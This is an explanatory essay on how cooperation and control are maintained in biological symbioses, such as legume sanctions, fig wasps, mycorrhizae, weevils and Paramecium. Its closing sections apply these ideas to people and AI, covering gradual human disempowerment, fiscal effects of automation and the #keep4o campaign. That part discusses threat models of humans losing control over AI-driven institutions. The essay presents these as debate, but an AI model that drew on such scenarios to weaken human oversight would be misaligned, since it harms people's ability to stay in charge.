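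A symbiont gets back little of the benefit of its help when the partners soon separate, because it has gone by the time its host is thriving. It also gets back little when many unrelated symbionts share a host, because cheats gain as much from the host's better health as the helper does. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, a mathematical study, gives the return to a symbiont as x(Rh + (1 − R)H), where h is how much this symbiont helps, H is the average help among all the host's symbionts, x is the value of their help to the host, and R is how closely related the symbionts are. The return depends entirely on the symbiont's own help when R is 1, because its neighbours are copies of it, and only on the average when R is 0.

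Using a general model of mutualism, Kevin Foster and Tom Wenseleers concluded in 2006 that cooperation between species evolves most easily when the benefit of helping is much larger than its cost, partners stay together, and the individuals of each species that share a partner are close relatives. Each condition makes fb > c easier to satisfy if f includes the benefit that returns to the helper's relatives. Symbionts that pass from a host parent to its offspring often meet the last two conditions.

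Peas, soybeans and other legumes don't meet these conditions, because each plant picks up several unrelated strains of rhizobia from the soil. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (2002), West, Kiers and colleagues used models to argue against two explanations for why rhizobia fix nitrogen anyway: that a bigger plant has more to give them, and that its roots leak food to the bacteria's relatives in the nearby soil.

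Feedback may be enough to prevent cheating in simpler partnerships. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) simulated a plant and a fungus that could not choose their partners. Feedback alone could keep the two cooperating, although the model also produced extinctions and periods of parasitism. This challenges the common assumption that every mutualism needs protection against cheats. But the model pairs one plant with one fungus, which keeps f high, whereas real plants often trade with several fungi at once.

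### Choosing partners and cutting them off

A host can also favor better partners, which is called partner choice. If a cooperator gains a partnership worth R with probability p, and a cheat gains it with probability q, cooperating is the better strategy when (p − q)R > c, where c is what a partner gives up by cooperating.

A host can sometimes get good partners without having to recognise them. *Economic game theory for mutualism and cooperation*, a review of work by economists and biologists, describes how the right incentives can screen out parasites, much as a job that pays only commission attracts people who expect to sell. Its examples range from plants that house ants to communities of microbes.

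Legumes cannot reliably keep out rhizobia that fix no nitrogen, so cooperation depends largely on what happens after the bacteria have settled in the root. In host sanctions, the host cuts resources to partners that fail to cooperate, or kills them. Suppose a partnership is worth R to the symbiont. A cooperator gives up c to help the host and keeps R − c. A cheat gives up nothing, but the host reduces its reward by a fraction s, which leaves R(1 − s). The symbiont does better by cooperating when R − c is greater than R(1 − s), or sR > c. With R = 10 and c = 2, a cooperator keeps 8 and an unpunished cheat keeps 10, so s must exceed 0.2.

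A partner can also cheat a little. If a strain saves a tenth of the cost, or 0.2 in this example, it comes out ahead unless the host reduces its reward by more than 2%. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that sanctions must therefore respond to small differences if small savings are profitable. Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) found in *Measured sanctions* that soybeans do adjust the severity of the punishment to how much nitrogen the bacteria fix.

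### What soybeans do when bacteria stop working

The best-known test of sanctions is an earlier soybean experiment, which Toby Kiers, Ford Denison and two colleagues published in 2003. Fixing nitrogen uses energy that the rhizobia in a root nodule could otherwise use to multiply. The researchers used a single strain and kept some of the bacteria from fixing much nitrogen, because a good strain and a bad one might have differed in other ways too. They did this by replacing the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained only a trace of nitrogen gas, which by their estimate cut fixation to about 1% of normal.

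The researchers did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules. In each case, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those in ordinary air. They also survived less well in sand over the next five months. Their nodules stayed smaller and had less oxygen inside within two days. Bacteria need oxygen to get energy from their food, and the plant controls how easily oxygen enters a nodule, so it probably imposes the sanction by restricting oxygen.

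The researchers thought it unlikely that the bacteria grew poorly because they lacked nitrogen themselves. They calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have given the bacteria enough nitrogen to quadruple in ten days.

In the formula, s was about 0.5, so cheating would benefit the bacteria only if fixing nitrogen took more than half of what they got from the plant. The experiment did not measure that share. The bacteria in argon may also have saved less energy than real cheats would, because the enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps using energy to make hydrogen gas when there is no nitrogen to fix.

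### Cheats that share a nodule

Each nodule in the soybean experiment contained only one strain, so the plant could punish cheating bacteria by punishing their nodule. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) explain that when cheats and cooperators share a nodule, or any other part that the host treats as a unit, the cheats can partly escape punishment by free-riding on the cooperators.

Suppose n unrelated bacteria found a nodule together, and the plant reduces the whole nodule's reward in proportion to the share of cheats among them. Let R be the fitness each bacterium gains from the full reward, c the fitness it gives up by helping, and s the fraction of the reward the plant withholds when all of them cheat. A bacterium that stops helping loses only sR/n of its own reward, and the rest of the penalty falls on its neighbours. Helping is therefore better than cheating only when sR/n > c. With R =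 10 and c = 2, s must exceed 0.4 if there are two founders. If there are five, helping is no better than cheating even when s = 1.

*Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that mixed nodules, which contain more than one strain of bacteria, are common in annual lupines growing in the field. It also reports that soybeans imposed only partial sanctions on nodules that fixed nitrogen at an intermediate rate, as a mixed nodule would. In the bean experiment in *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating*, researchers gave plants a normal strain and a mutant that could not fix nitrogen. About 40% of the nodules contained both, and there the mutants outcompeted the normal bacteria.

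In principle a plant could punish individual bacteria within a nodule, but in peas this would achieve little. The bacteria that fix nitrogen in pea nodules lose the ability to reproduce, and only their undeveloped relatives, which never fixed any, return to the soil. Punishment affects the next generation only if it reaches those relatives. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, inoculated peas with pairs of strains that differed in how well they fixed nitrogen. They found that the plants punish whole nodules and not single cells, so a poor strain could escape punishment by getting into a good strain's nodule.

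The value of s depends on which other strains the plant has, as well as on what the strain itself does. In 2021, Annet Westhoek, Lindsay Turnbull and colleagues gave peas a strain that fixed nitrogen at an intermediate rate. Its nodules grew large and healthy when the only other strain fixed none, but stayed small when the other strain fixed more.

### Wasps that arrive without pollen

Jandér and Herre compared sanctions in six related species of fig tree in Panama. Two are pollinated passively, with figs that produce so much pollen that it covers the wasps as they leave, and the wasps carry it to the next fig without any effort on their part. The other four are pollinated actively by female wasps, which collect pollen, carry it in pockets on their bodies, and place it on the flowers of the next fig. These trees can make much less pollen, but they rely on the wasps to collect and deliver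 it.

Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, removed the male flowers from ripening figs so that the wasps inside emerged without pollen. They then put one wasp, with or without pollen, into each new fig and counted her offspring. A fig tree can drop an unpollinated fig, which kills all the larvae in it, or keep it but let fewer larvae develop. In *Ficus citrifolia*, an unpollinated fig was only 2.8% as likely to mature as a pollinated one, and those that matured produced 4.9% as many wasps. Multiplying these figures gives a wasp without pollen about 0.14% as many offspring as a wasp with pollen.

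| Fig species | Pollination | Offspring of a wasp without pollen, relative to one with pollen | Wild wasps without pollen | Wasps that were alone in their fig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F. citrifolia* | Active | 0.14% | 0.3% | 52% |
| *F. nymphaefolia* | Active | 16% | 0.3% | 24% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | Active | 44% | 1% | 71% |
| *F. popenoei* | Active | 67% | 5% | 7% |
| *F. maxima* and *F. insipida* | Passive | No reduction | None of 2,151 | Not measured |

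The passively pollinated trees imposed no sanctions, and their wasps had no easy way to cheat. Among the other four species, wild wasps without pollen were most common where sanctions were weakest. The correlation was almost perfect, but it is based on only four species.

*F. popenoei* may be even easier to cheat than its sanctions suggest, because most of its wasps share a fig with others. If the tree sanctions whole figs, a wasp without pollen can escape punishment when another wasp has pollinated the flowers. Jandér and Herre found no significant relationship across the four species between sharing figs and arriving without pollen, but a sample of four species was unlikely to reveal one.

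Jandér and Herre don't know whether daughters inherit the tendency to carry no pollen, or whether the wasps gain anything by it. Some wasps may have failed to collect any. If daughters don't inherit the tendency, sanctions cannot make it rarer over the generations, and something else must explain the correlation.

### When both sides can choose

A fig wasp enters only one fig, because she dies inside it. A plant and the mycorrhizal fungi on its roots trade repeatedly, and each can have several partners at once. The fungi collect phosphorus and other minerals from the soil and exchange them for the plant's carbon.

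In 2011 Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues studied these exchanges from both sides in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*. They gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a heavier form of carbon and found that more of it went to the fungi that were better suppliers of phosphorus. The fungi in turn passed more phosphorus to the roots that provided more carbon. In Milius's report for Science News, Jason Hoeksema, an outside ecologist, said the data support the idea of a "mycorrhizal market" with competition on both sides. Discover's *The world's biggest market* contrasts this with legumes, whose rhizobia cannot retaliate when a plant starves them of oxygen.

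This works only if the plant can direct its carbon to particular fungi. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* models the competition between better and worse fungi and represents this ability as a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the fungi compete for carbon on equal terms, and at 1, only the better fungus gets any. The number is probably higher where better and worse fungi occupy different parts of the root, for the same reason that sanctions work better on unmixed nodules.

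A partner may also keep trade going by preventing the other from managing alone. Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues (2016, *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance*) used a model to show that a mutualist can profit by limiting its partner's own access to a resource, because the partner then accepts worse terms for it. This sustained cooperation in conditions where it would otherwise have collapsed. The restricted partner was better off in some cases and worse off in others, which is another reason not to take dependence as a sign of benefit.

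### Punishment or thrift?

Biologists agree that hosts withdraw support from poor partners, but they disagree about why. In *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (2010), Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues compared hosts to employers who cannot watch their staff at work, and argued that a host need not have evolved to punish cheats. Plants generally cut their investment in a shoot, flower or root that is damaged or short of resources, and on this view they treat a nodule that produces no nitrogen the same way. One of the researchers, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010), said that a cheat seems to be "treated like any other environmental setback, such as infertile soil".

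They also used a model to argue that punishment is unlikely to evolve from scratch if it reduces the punisher's own fitness. A plant that punished bad bacteria in this way would improve the soil for every plant that grew there later, including its competitors' offspring, but only the punishing plant would lose fitness.

Nitrogen fertiliser provides a way to tell the explanations apart. A plant that punishes cheats should go on supporting bacteria that do their job, whereas a plant that merely invests where returns are best should shut down even good nodules when it can get nitrogen more easily from the soil. Weyl and colleagues concluded that the published data on legumes fit the second explanation. They drew the same conclusion about yuccas, which drop flowers in which moths have laid too many eggs.

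Kiers, Denison and two other biologists replied in 2011 that Weyl and colleagues had misread the research on sanctions. They said that a host that distributes resources efficiently gives less to poor partners, that the harm to those partners is a side effect, and that nobody had meant that hosts spend extra resources to discipline their symbionts. The biologists also pointed out that a host usually has many symbionts, and they objected to the 2010 paper's description of legume biology.

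The two sides agreed on a good deal. In *Reply to Kiers et al*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) accepted the account of efficient distribution but called it partner-fidelity feedback, and added that feedback can work with many symbionts if a host responds separately to each nodule or flower. They stood by their account of legumes and noted that the argon experiment assumes plants cannot detect how much nitrogen gas is around them. If plants can, the soybeans may have been responding to the low level of nitrogen gas rather than to bacteria that were not fixing it.

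Much of this dispute is about how to define sanctions. If they are cuts in resources to partners that fail to cooperate, soybeans impose them, and the condition sR > c is the same regardless of why the cuts evolved. Their origin matters, however, for predicting when they will fail. A host that responds to the benefit it receives rather than to its partners' behaviour will stop rewarding good partners once their help is no longer worth having. A 2015 study by Dylan Weese and colleagues provides some evidence for this. It compared rhizobia from plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years with rhizobia from unfertilised plots. Plants grown with bacteria from the fertilised plots produced 17 to 30% less biomass.

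A more recent experiment suggests that plants do more than withdraw investment. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) studied barrel medic, the relative of clover whose small proteins make its bacteria swell. They simulated cheating with mutant bacteria and with argon, and also gave some plants nitrogen fertiliser. The plants responded to cheats by shutting down functions that support the symbiosis and turning on defences. A defensive reaction looks more like punishment than withdrawing investment does. But plants must have been fighting off harmful microbes long before they housed rhizobia, so they may have adapted an old response to a new use. Jandér and Herre similarly think that fig sanctions are a modified version of the way nearly all plants drop unpollinated flowers.

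### Are there enough cheats to matter?

Megan Frederickson, Weyl's co-author, reviewed the evidence on yuccas, figs and legumes in 2013 and concluded that cheats are too uncommon to have selected for sanctions in any of them. *Cheaters must prosper*, a later review, used a stricter definition than most earlier work, counting a partner as a cheat only if it gains fitness relative to others of its kind by means that reduce its partner's fitness. The review found many reports of poor partners but very little evidence that any of them met this definition. The fig wasps that carry no pollen don't clearly meet it, since nobody has shown that they gain anything.

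Rhizobia are a harder case. Kiers and Denison's 2003 paper describes strains that fix little or no nitrogen as common in some soils. Westhoek and colleagues describe strains that fix none as rare in the field and mediocre ones as common. A mediocre strain might be a mild cheat, or it might be well suited to a different plant.

Cheats could also be rare today because sanctions work, so their rarity does not prove that they were always rare. There is some evidence for this in fig wasps, where wasps without pollen are most common where sanctions are weakest. But if imposing sanctions reduces the host's fitness and cheats are very rare, hosts that stop imposing them should do better.

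Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, simulated hosts that could direct help to the more cooperative symbionts, though doing so reduced the fitness of both hosts and symbionts. At first the choosy hosts did well, and cooperative symbionts replaced the others. Once nearly all the symbionts were cooperative, choosing brought no benefit, so hosts that did not choose took over. Less cooperative symbionts then spread, and cooperation collapsed.

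Cooperation survived if enough new symbionts kept arriving from a population that still contained poor ones. When newcomers made up one in 100,000 of the symbionts each generation, cooperation collapsed. At one in 10,000 it rose and fell in cycles, and at one in 100 it was stable. Mutations that regularly made some symbionts less cooperative also stabilised it. The migration figures depend on the fitness gains and losses that Foster and Kokko assumed, so they don't show how many cheats a real partnership needs. The collapse happens only if choosing partners reduces the host's fitness enough. If, as Weyl and colleagues argue, hosts withdraw support from poor partners because this saves resources, the response can persist without any cheats.

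## Who controls whom inside a symbiosis?

A legume can starve bacteria that have already settled in its root nodules. Many hosts also determine where their symbionts live, how many there are and whether they can reproduce. Biologists call this host control. It matters for the comparison with mitochondria because two partners can need each other equally while only one controls the other.

### Partners or captives

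In "Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual", Keeling and McCutcheon (2017) questioned the common assumption that nutritional symbioses and organelles are mutualisms, and described these relationships as power struggles. On this view, many endosymbionts are captives. Captivity here means that a bacterium would leave more descendants outside the host, or that its descendants can never leave, and does not imply that the bacterium suffers.

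Whether a symbiont gains depends on what it is compared with. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) notes that this uncertainty extends even to organelles. A mitochondrion has lost nearly all its ancestor's genes and can no longer live outside its host cell. But few free-living bacteria have left as many copies of themselves as the ancestor of mitochondria, whose descendants live in almost every animal and plant cell.

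The single-celled *Euplotes* needs a resident bacterium, often *Polynucleobacter*, to survive. Vittorio Boscaro, Keeling and colleagues concluded from the bacterium's genome that *Euplotes* repeatedly takes in fresh *Polynucleobacter* from the water and later replaces them. In UBC Science's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017), Keeling compares the bacterium's position to "death row", safe and well fed in the short term but "not a good place to be". This genomic evidence concerns the long-term fate of bacterial lineages. A bacterium inside *Euplotes* might still divide faster than one in the water.

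*The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness*, a 2024 analysis that pooled earlier experiments, found no general gain or loss in fitness for symbionts that live with a host. This undermines the assumption of mutual benefit, but it doesn't show that most symbionts are captives.

If so many partnerships are one-sided, their survival for hundreds of millions of years needs explaining. *Symbiosis becoming permanent: Survival of the luckiest* (Keeling, McCutcheon and Doolittle, 2015) attributes much of it to luck. Cells have probably taken in bacteria countless times, and most of those associations have disappeared. The few that remain may not have begun as better partnerships than the rest. All living eukaryotes descend from one ancestral species, but similar lineages may have existed alongside it and died out. Luck's role is hard to test because failed associations leave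 few traces. Luck may also not be the only explanation, since mitochondria have protections against genetic decay that *Buchnera* lacks.

Many theories of the eukaryotic cell's origin begin with two microbes that benefited each other. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* warns against assuming this. Mutualism is widespread among bacteria and archaea, yet the review recognises only one presumed case of one of them coming to live permanently inside another, the case that produced mitochondria. Mutual benefit alone evidently rarely leads to endosymbiosis.

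### Confinement in weevils

Cereal weevils keep their bacterium, *Sodalis pierantonius*, inside special cells called bacteriocytes. It replaced *Nardonella*, and its genome is still nearly as large as that of *E. coli*. When researchers inject the bacterium into a weevil's body cavity, the insect produces antimicrobial peptides, short proteins that kill or disable microbes. Inside the bacteriocytes, the weevil makes mainly one of these, coleoptericin-A.

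In 2011 Login and colleagues found this peptide inside the bacteria. In laboratory tests it could kill *E. coli*, but under milder conditions it only stopped the cells from dividing, and they grew into giants that resembled the weevil's bacteria. The peptide binds to the helper protein GroEL, and mutations in the *E. coli* gene for GroEL also produce giant cells. *Endosymbiont Tolerance and Control within Insect Hosts* reports that the weevil's bacteria began dividing again when the researchers silenced its gene for the peptide. According to *Unraveling the Role of Antimicrobial Peptides in Insects*, the bacteria also left the bacteriocytes and infected the surrounding tissue.

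The weevils may have had this means of control before they acquired this bacterium. Sørensen and colleagues note that antibodies against coleoptericin-A also react with *Nardonella* taken from a palm weevil.

Confinement protects the bacteria as well. In *Efficient compartmentalization in insect bacteriomes protects symbiotic bacteria from host immune system*, researchers triggered weevils' immune defences with fragments of bacterial cell wall. The organ that contains the bacteriocytes also responded, but the researchers found the resulting peptides only outside that organ, and the bacteria's gene activity did not change.

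A host that limits its symbionts' numbers can also weaken selection for symbionts that give less, because genetic drift is stronger in small populations. In the models of Lynch and colleagues, each host cell contains K symbionts, and at many sites in its genome a symbiont can carry either a variant that provisions the host or one that doesn't. Provisioning reduces the symbiont's reproduction by a fraction β. The simplest version leaves out selection on hosts for better symbionts and movement of symbionts between hosts. In that version, if mutations are equally common in both directions, the expected share of sites with the provisioning variant is e^(−2Kβ) / (1 + e^(−2Kβ)). With β = 0.001, the share is 45% when a cell contains 100 symbionts, 12% when it contains 1,000 and practically zero when it contains 10,000.

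### Bacteria that can no longer divide

Some legumes use similar peptides to end their bacteria's reproduction altogether. *Impact of Plant Peptides on Symbiotic Nodule Development and Functioning* reports that Martinus Beijerinck, one of the first scientists to study nodule bacteria, described this loss in broad beans about 130 years ago. In 2010, Van de Velde and colleagues identified a cause by putting eight peptide genes from barrel medic into *Lotus japonicus*, a legume that lacks such genes and whose nodule bacteria can normally still divide. *Symbiotic Outcome Modified by the Diversification* reports that at least one of the peptides made the bacteria longer, leakier and less able to reproduce. Some of the peptides also stopped free-living rhizobia from dividing, at doses too low to kill them.

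Legumes differ in their use of these peptides. *Molecular Weapons Contribute to Intracellular Rhizobia Accommodation Within Legume Host Cell* reports that licorice has seven of the genes and barrel medic more than 700. Bacteria grow longer in species that have more of them. Soybeans and common beans leave their bacteria able to divide. *Varietas Delectat* reports that the ability to stop division permanently arose at least five times among legumes, and that bacteria fix nitrogen more efficiently in plants that do this, which suggests why selection might favour it. Aphids may control *Buchnera* with small peptides of their own, according to *Aphid BCR4 Structure and Activity Uncover a New Defensin Peptide Superfamily*.

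A bacterium that can no longer divide will leave no more descendants, but its strain may still do well because undeveloped relatives in the same nodule return to the soil. The word "captive" therefore fits the individual cell better than the strain.

### What the algae in *Paramecium* get

*Paramecium bursaria* supplies the algae living inside it with nitrogen and receives sugar and oxygen in return. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* quotes an estimate that the algae release 57% of the carbon they capture from carbon dioxide. Both partners can live alone, so Lowe, Minter and colleagues could measure what each gained or lost from living together. For *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (2016), they grew *Paramecium* with and without algae, and the algae by themselves, at a range of light levels, starting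 with darkness.

In the dark, *Paramecium* with algae died faster than they reproduced. At intermediate light, they did no better than those without algae. In the brightest light, they grew about five times as fast as those without algae when food was scarce, and about twice as fast when it was plentiful.

The algae did not gain under any of these conditions. When they grew alone, their numbers rose steadily with the light. Inside *Paramecium*, their numbers peaked in dim light and were lowest in the brightest. Bright light did not seem to harm the algae, since they grew well in it outside the host, so the host was probably keeping their numbers down. Each alga makes more sugar in bright light, so the host needs fewer. Some algae escaped and lived freely in the cultures, but only at light levels where the host gained nothing from them.

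The algae inside *Paramecium* also used light less efficiently than those outside, a sign of poor nutrition. Lowe and colleagues infer that the host restricts their nitrogen, although they could not measure the flow directly. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* (2025) reports that *Paramecium* continually digests some of its algae, even when it has other food, and digests more of them in the dark and when starving.

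In Microbiology Society's *Friends with benefits, or exploitation?*, Lowe calls the relationship between the host cell and its algae "almost certainly an exploitation". But the experiments included no predators, and algae in a pond may gain protection from living inside a larger cell. Kamal, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that the terms of the relationship can also change with the environment for a different single-celled host and its alga.

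Exploitation by the host may be enough to start an endosymbiosis. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024) argue in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* that the host's self-interest can explain the origin if the host has enough control. Whether exploitation leads to a permanent merger is less clear. In Law and Dieckmann's model it did, because defence made the victim worse at living alone. Lowe and colleagues expect the opposite in *Paramecium*, because a conflict of interests should favour partners that can still live alone.

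### How losing genes can hand over control

The amoeba *Paulinella* may have gained control over its photosynthetic organelle, the chromatophore, largely by accident. *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* (Gabr, Stephens and Bhattacharya, 2022) examines two functions that the amoeba and the chromatophore's ancestor could each perform, making nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA) and copying DNA. If the chromatophore loses a gene for one step in making nucleotides, it can survive on the amoeba's version of the enzyme or its product. But every later step then depends on what the amoeba provides, so losing a single gene in the middle of a pathway can give the host control over the whole pathway.

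The chromatophore of *Paulinella micropora* has lost most of the genes for making the compound that cells turn into two of the four DNA letters. Of the 13 proteins identified for copying its DNA, four now come only from genes in the nucleus. Eight, including the protein that unwinds the DNA and most parts of the complex that builds the new strand, still come only from the chromatophore's own genes. Gabr and colleagues suggest that these proteins must be present in exact proportions, which would be hard to maintain if some came from outside the chromatophore.

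Researchers also propose that the amoeba can interfere with an alarm signal that bacteria use to stop growing when they are starved. An enzyme made from a gene in the amoeba's nucleus converts one form of the signal into another. But the chromatophore has its own gene for making and breaking down the signal, so control would be shared.

A second species, *Paulinella chromatophora*, lacks the same chromatophore genes. The two species separated about 60 million years ago, so the losses probably happened before then. Gabr and colleagues looked mainly at which genes were present, and nobody has yet shown that the amoeba uses them to regulate the chromatophore. For two of the four copying proteins, the nuclear genes that serve the chromatophore are active at a low, constant level day and night, so there is no sign that the amoeba uses them to time the chromatophore's division.

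### Bacteria that manipulate insects

*Wolbachia* infects between 25% and 70% of insects, according to *Metabolic Contributions of an Alphaproteobacterial Endosymbiont in the Apicomplexan Cardiosporidium cionae*. Some strains kill their hosts' sons, turn genetic males into females or make females reproduce without mating. Males rarely pass the bacterium on, so each of these effects can help it spread if it increases the number of infected daughters.

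In the wasp *Asobara tabida*, daughters die because of another kind of manipulation, cytoplasmic incompatibility. Males infected with *Wolbachia* produce altered sperm, and the embryos die unless the egg contains a compatible strain.

Suppose a fraction p of males are infected, and an uninfected female who mates with one loses a fraction s of her offspring. Uninfected females then lose a fraction ps of their offspring on average. Infected females avoid this loss, but the infection itself reduces their offspring by a fraction c. If every daughter of an infected mother inherits the bacterium, it spreads when ps > c. With s = 0.8 and c = 0.05, it spreads once more than about 6% of males carry it, although an infected population has lower fitness than an uninfected one.

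Below that level, the infection dies out, which is why Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, say that such bacteria must increase their hosts' fitness to spread at first. They add that researchers have often assumed, without demonstrating it, that manipulation harms the host. They also say that theory predicts cytoplasmic incompatibility will weaken over time. *Wolbachia* can therefore control which embryos survive without necessarily being a parasite in every respect.

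### What gives a partner control

One partner can control the other through its supplies, its replication, or the genes and signals that regulate both. *Paramecium* appears to ration nitrogen to its algae, weevils and barrel medic block cell division in their bacteria, and *Wolbachia* determines which of its hosts' embryos develop. A partner can have control even when it needs the other to survive. For example, *Euplotes* dies without a resident bacterium, but it can replace the one it has.

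Neither size nor the age of the association determines which partner has control. *Wolbachia* can manipulate insects far larger than itself. Weevils control a bacterium they acquired about 20 million years ago, while *Paulinella*'s much older chromatophore still makes most of the proteins that copy its own DNA. The partner that started the association does not always control it either. The fungi that now feed some cicadas evidently descend from parasites that attacked them, and Lynch and colleagues suggest that the ancestor of mitochondria may also have been a parasite. By the same reasoning, building AI systems would not by itself keep people in control of them.

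After a merger, it becomes harder to say which partner is in control, because their genes mix. The nuclei of plants and algae contain about 600 to 1,000 genes from the chloroplast's bacterial ancestor, and the nuclei of other eukaryotes also contain many genes of bacterial origin. A plant's nucleus therefore controls its chloroplasts partly with genes from the chloroplasts' own ancestor. Gruber notes that biologists call mitochondria and chloroplasts by the name of the species they live in. The two partners are easier to tell apart in *Paulinella*, where Gabr and colleagues found no sign that any of the nuclear genes for copying the chromatophore's DNA came from the chromatophore.

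## What would keep people and AI systems useful to each other?

Feedback, choice and sanctions can keep different species cooperating, and each has a rough counterpart between people and AI. But an AI system earns nothing for itself. A company builds it, sells access to it and decides when to change or retire it, so the company's reasons for treating people well matter as much as the system's behaviour.

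### Why institutions have needed people

A company whose AI system helps its customers can charge them more, and a state that educates its people collects more tax. Suppose schooling costs the state 100 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 400. If the state takes 30% of the extra earnings, it gets back 120, so the schooling pays for itself even if the government cares nothing for the pupil. If competition from AI halves the gain in earnings, the state gets back only 60, less than it spent. Partner-fidelity feedback, in which helping a partner brings benefits back to the helper, likewise fails when those benefits no longer cover what the helper gives up.

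Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems could not run without human workers, officials and taxpayers. AI that does the work better or more cheaply weakens both kinds of influence. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as employers replace staff when that saves money and governments favour their sources of revenue. The changes can reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich with few employees can press for laws that favour more automation.

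The closest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and depends little on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent much of their oil income on their citizens while giving them little say in government. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has given its citizens both the benefits of oil income and a say in government. Oil states therefore support a narrower argument, that a government that doesn't need its people's labour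 may still provide for them, but the people have less power to insist on it.

People may lose influence well before machines replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI. If the people in those teams defer to the AI on value judgments, and the teams still outperform people working alone, an increasing amount of important work will reflect values that the workers would not have chosen on their own.

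### Owners, taxpayers and voters

One objection is that people could live on what they own. A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that shareholders already profit from companies they don't understand. If AI systems ran companies, people could still collect dividends and use AI advisers to invest as skilfully as anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues answer with Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which argues that owners may struggle to keep their share of a radically changing economy. Someone who holds a little of every established company can miss the new ones that produce most of the growth. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on investments needs that protection more than someone with a job, who can lose her savings and still eat, and she would need it just as the state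 came to need her less. This reply is stronger against the idea that ordinary people would be safe than against the idea that some people would stay rich.

Taxes could spread the gains, but they depend on the state too, and existing taxes may not capture them. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises economic output by 12%, but government deficits grow because income shifts from labour to capital, which member states tax less heavily, while public services expand with demand. The model leaves out job losses, which would probably make the deficits larger. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that in Britain a tax on robots would miss the larger profit, which goes to whoever owns the AI software. Ordinary corporation tax would collect almost nothing either, because companies can deduct the software's licence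 fees from their taxable profits. The paper favours a levy on AI revenue. It adds that more competition between AI developers would shrink the profit, which would help consumers but leave the state with less to tax.

Voters could insist on such a levy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in His Majesty's name, though the king has no say in how the government spends it. This example doesn't show that power can shift slowly and unnoticed, however, since Parliament won control through a civil war, an execution and the overthrow of another king.

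*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by a sympathetic critic, accepts that human cultures have so far had to keep people productive and alive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. But the critic thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment is convincing only if AI systems don't do what their developers want or a few people gain control of AI. If the systems obey and many people control them, it is hard to see who would disempower those people. Defenders reply that an AI system could faithfully serve a ministry or company without serving any person in it, and that officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. The critic asks why the officials would not notice and change its instructions. Much of the disagreement is about that question, and there are no cases yet that could settle it.

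Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see themselves losing influence organise, strike, boycott and change governments, and Jedlička thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He is right that these accounts give opposition too small a part. But opposition works partly because strikers do necessary work, which gives them power that automation would take away.

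### Leaving a supplier, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

People can also reward good AI systems by choosing them over bad ones. This only works if they can tell which system serves them better and can leave the worse one without losing too much. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) applies the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice") to AI. It cites research on older online services, where customers who cannot take their data with them lose bargaining power when the service raises its price or gets worse. People lose bargaining power in a similar way when they have spent a year learning how a particular AI model responds, even if a rival model is just as capable.

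When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed personal attachment to it. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others mourned it as a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why these users protested but not how most users felt.

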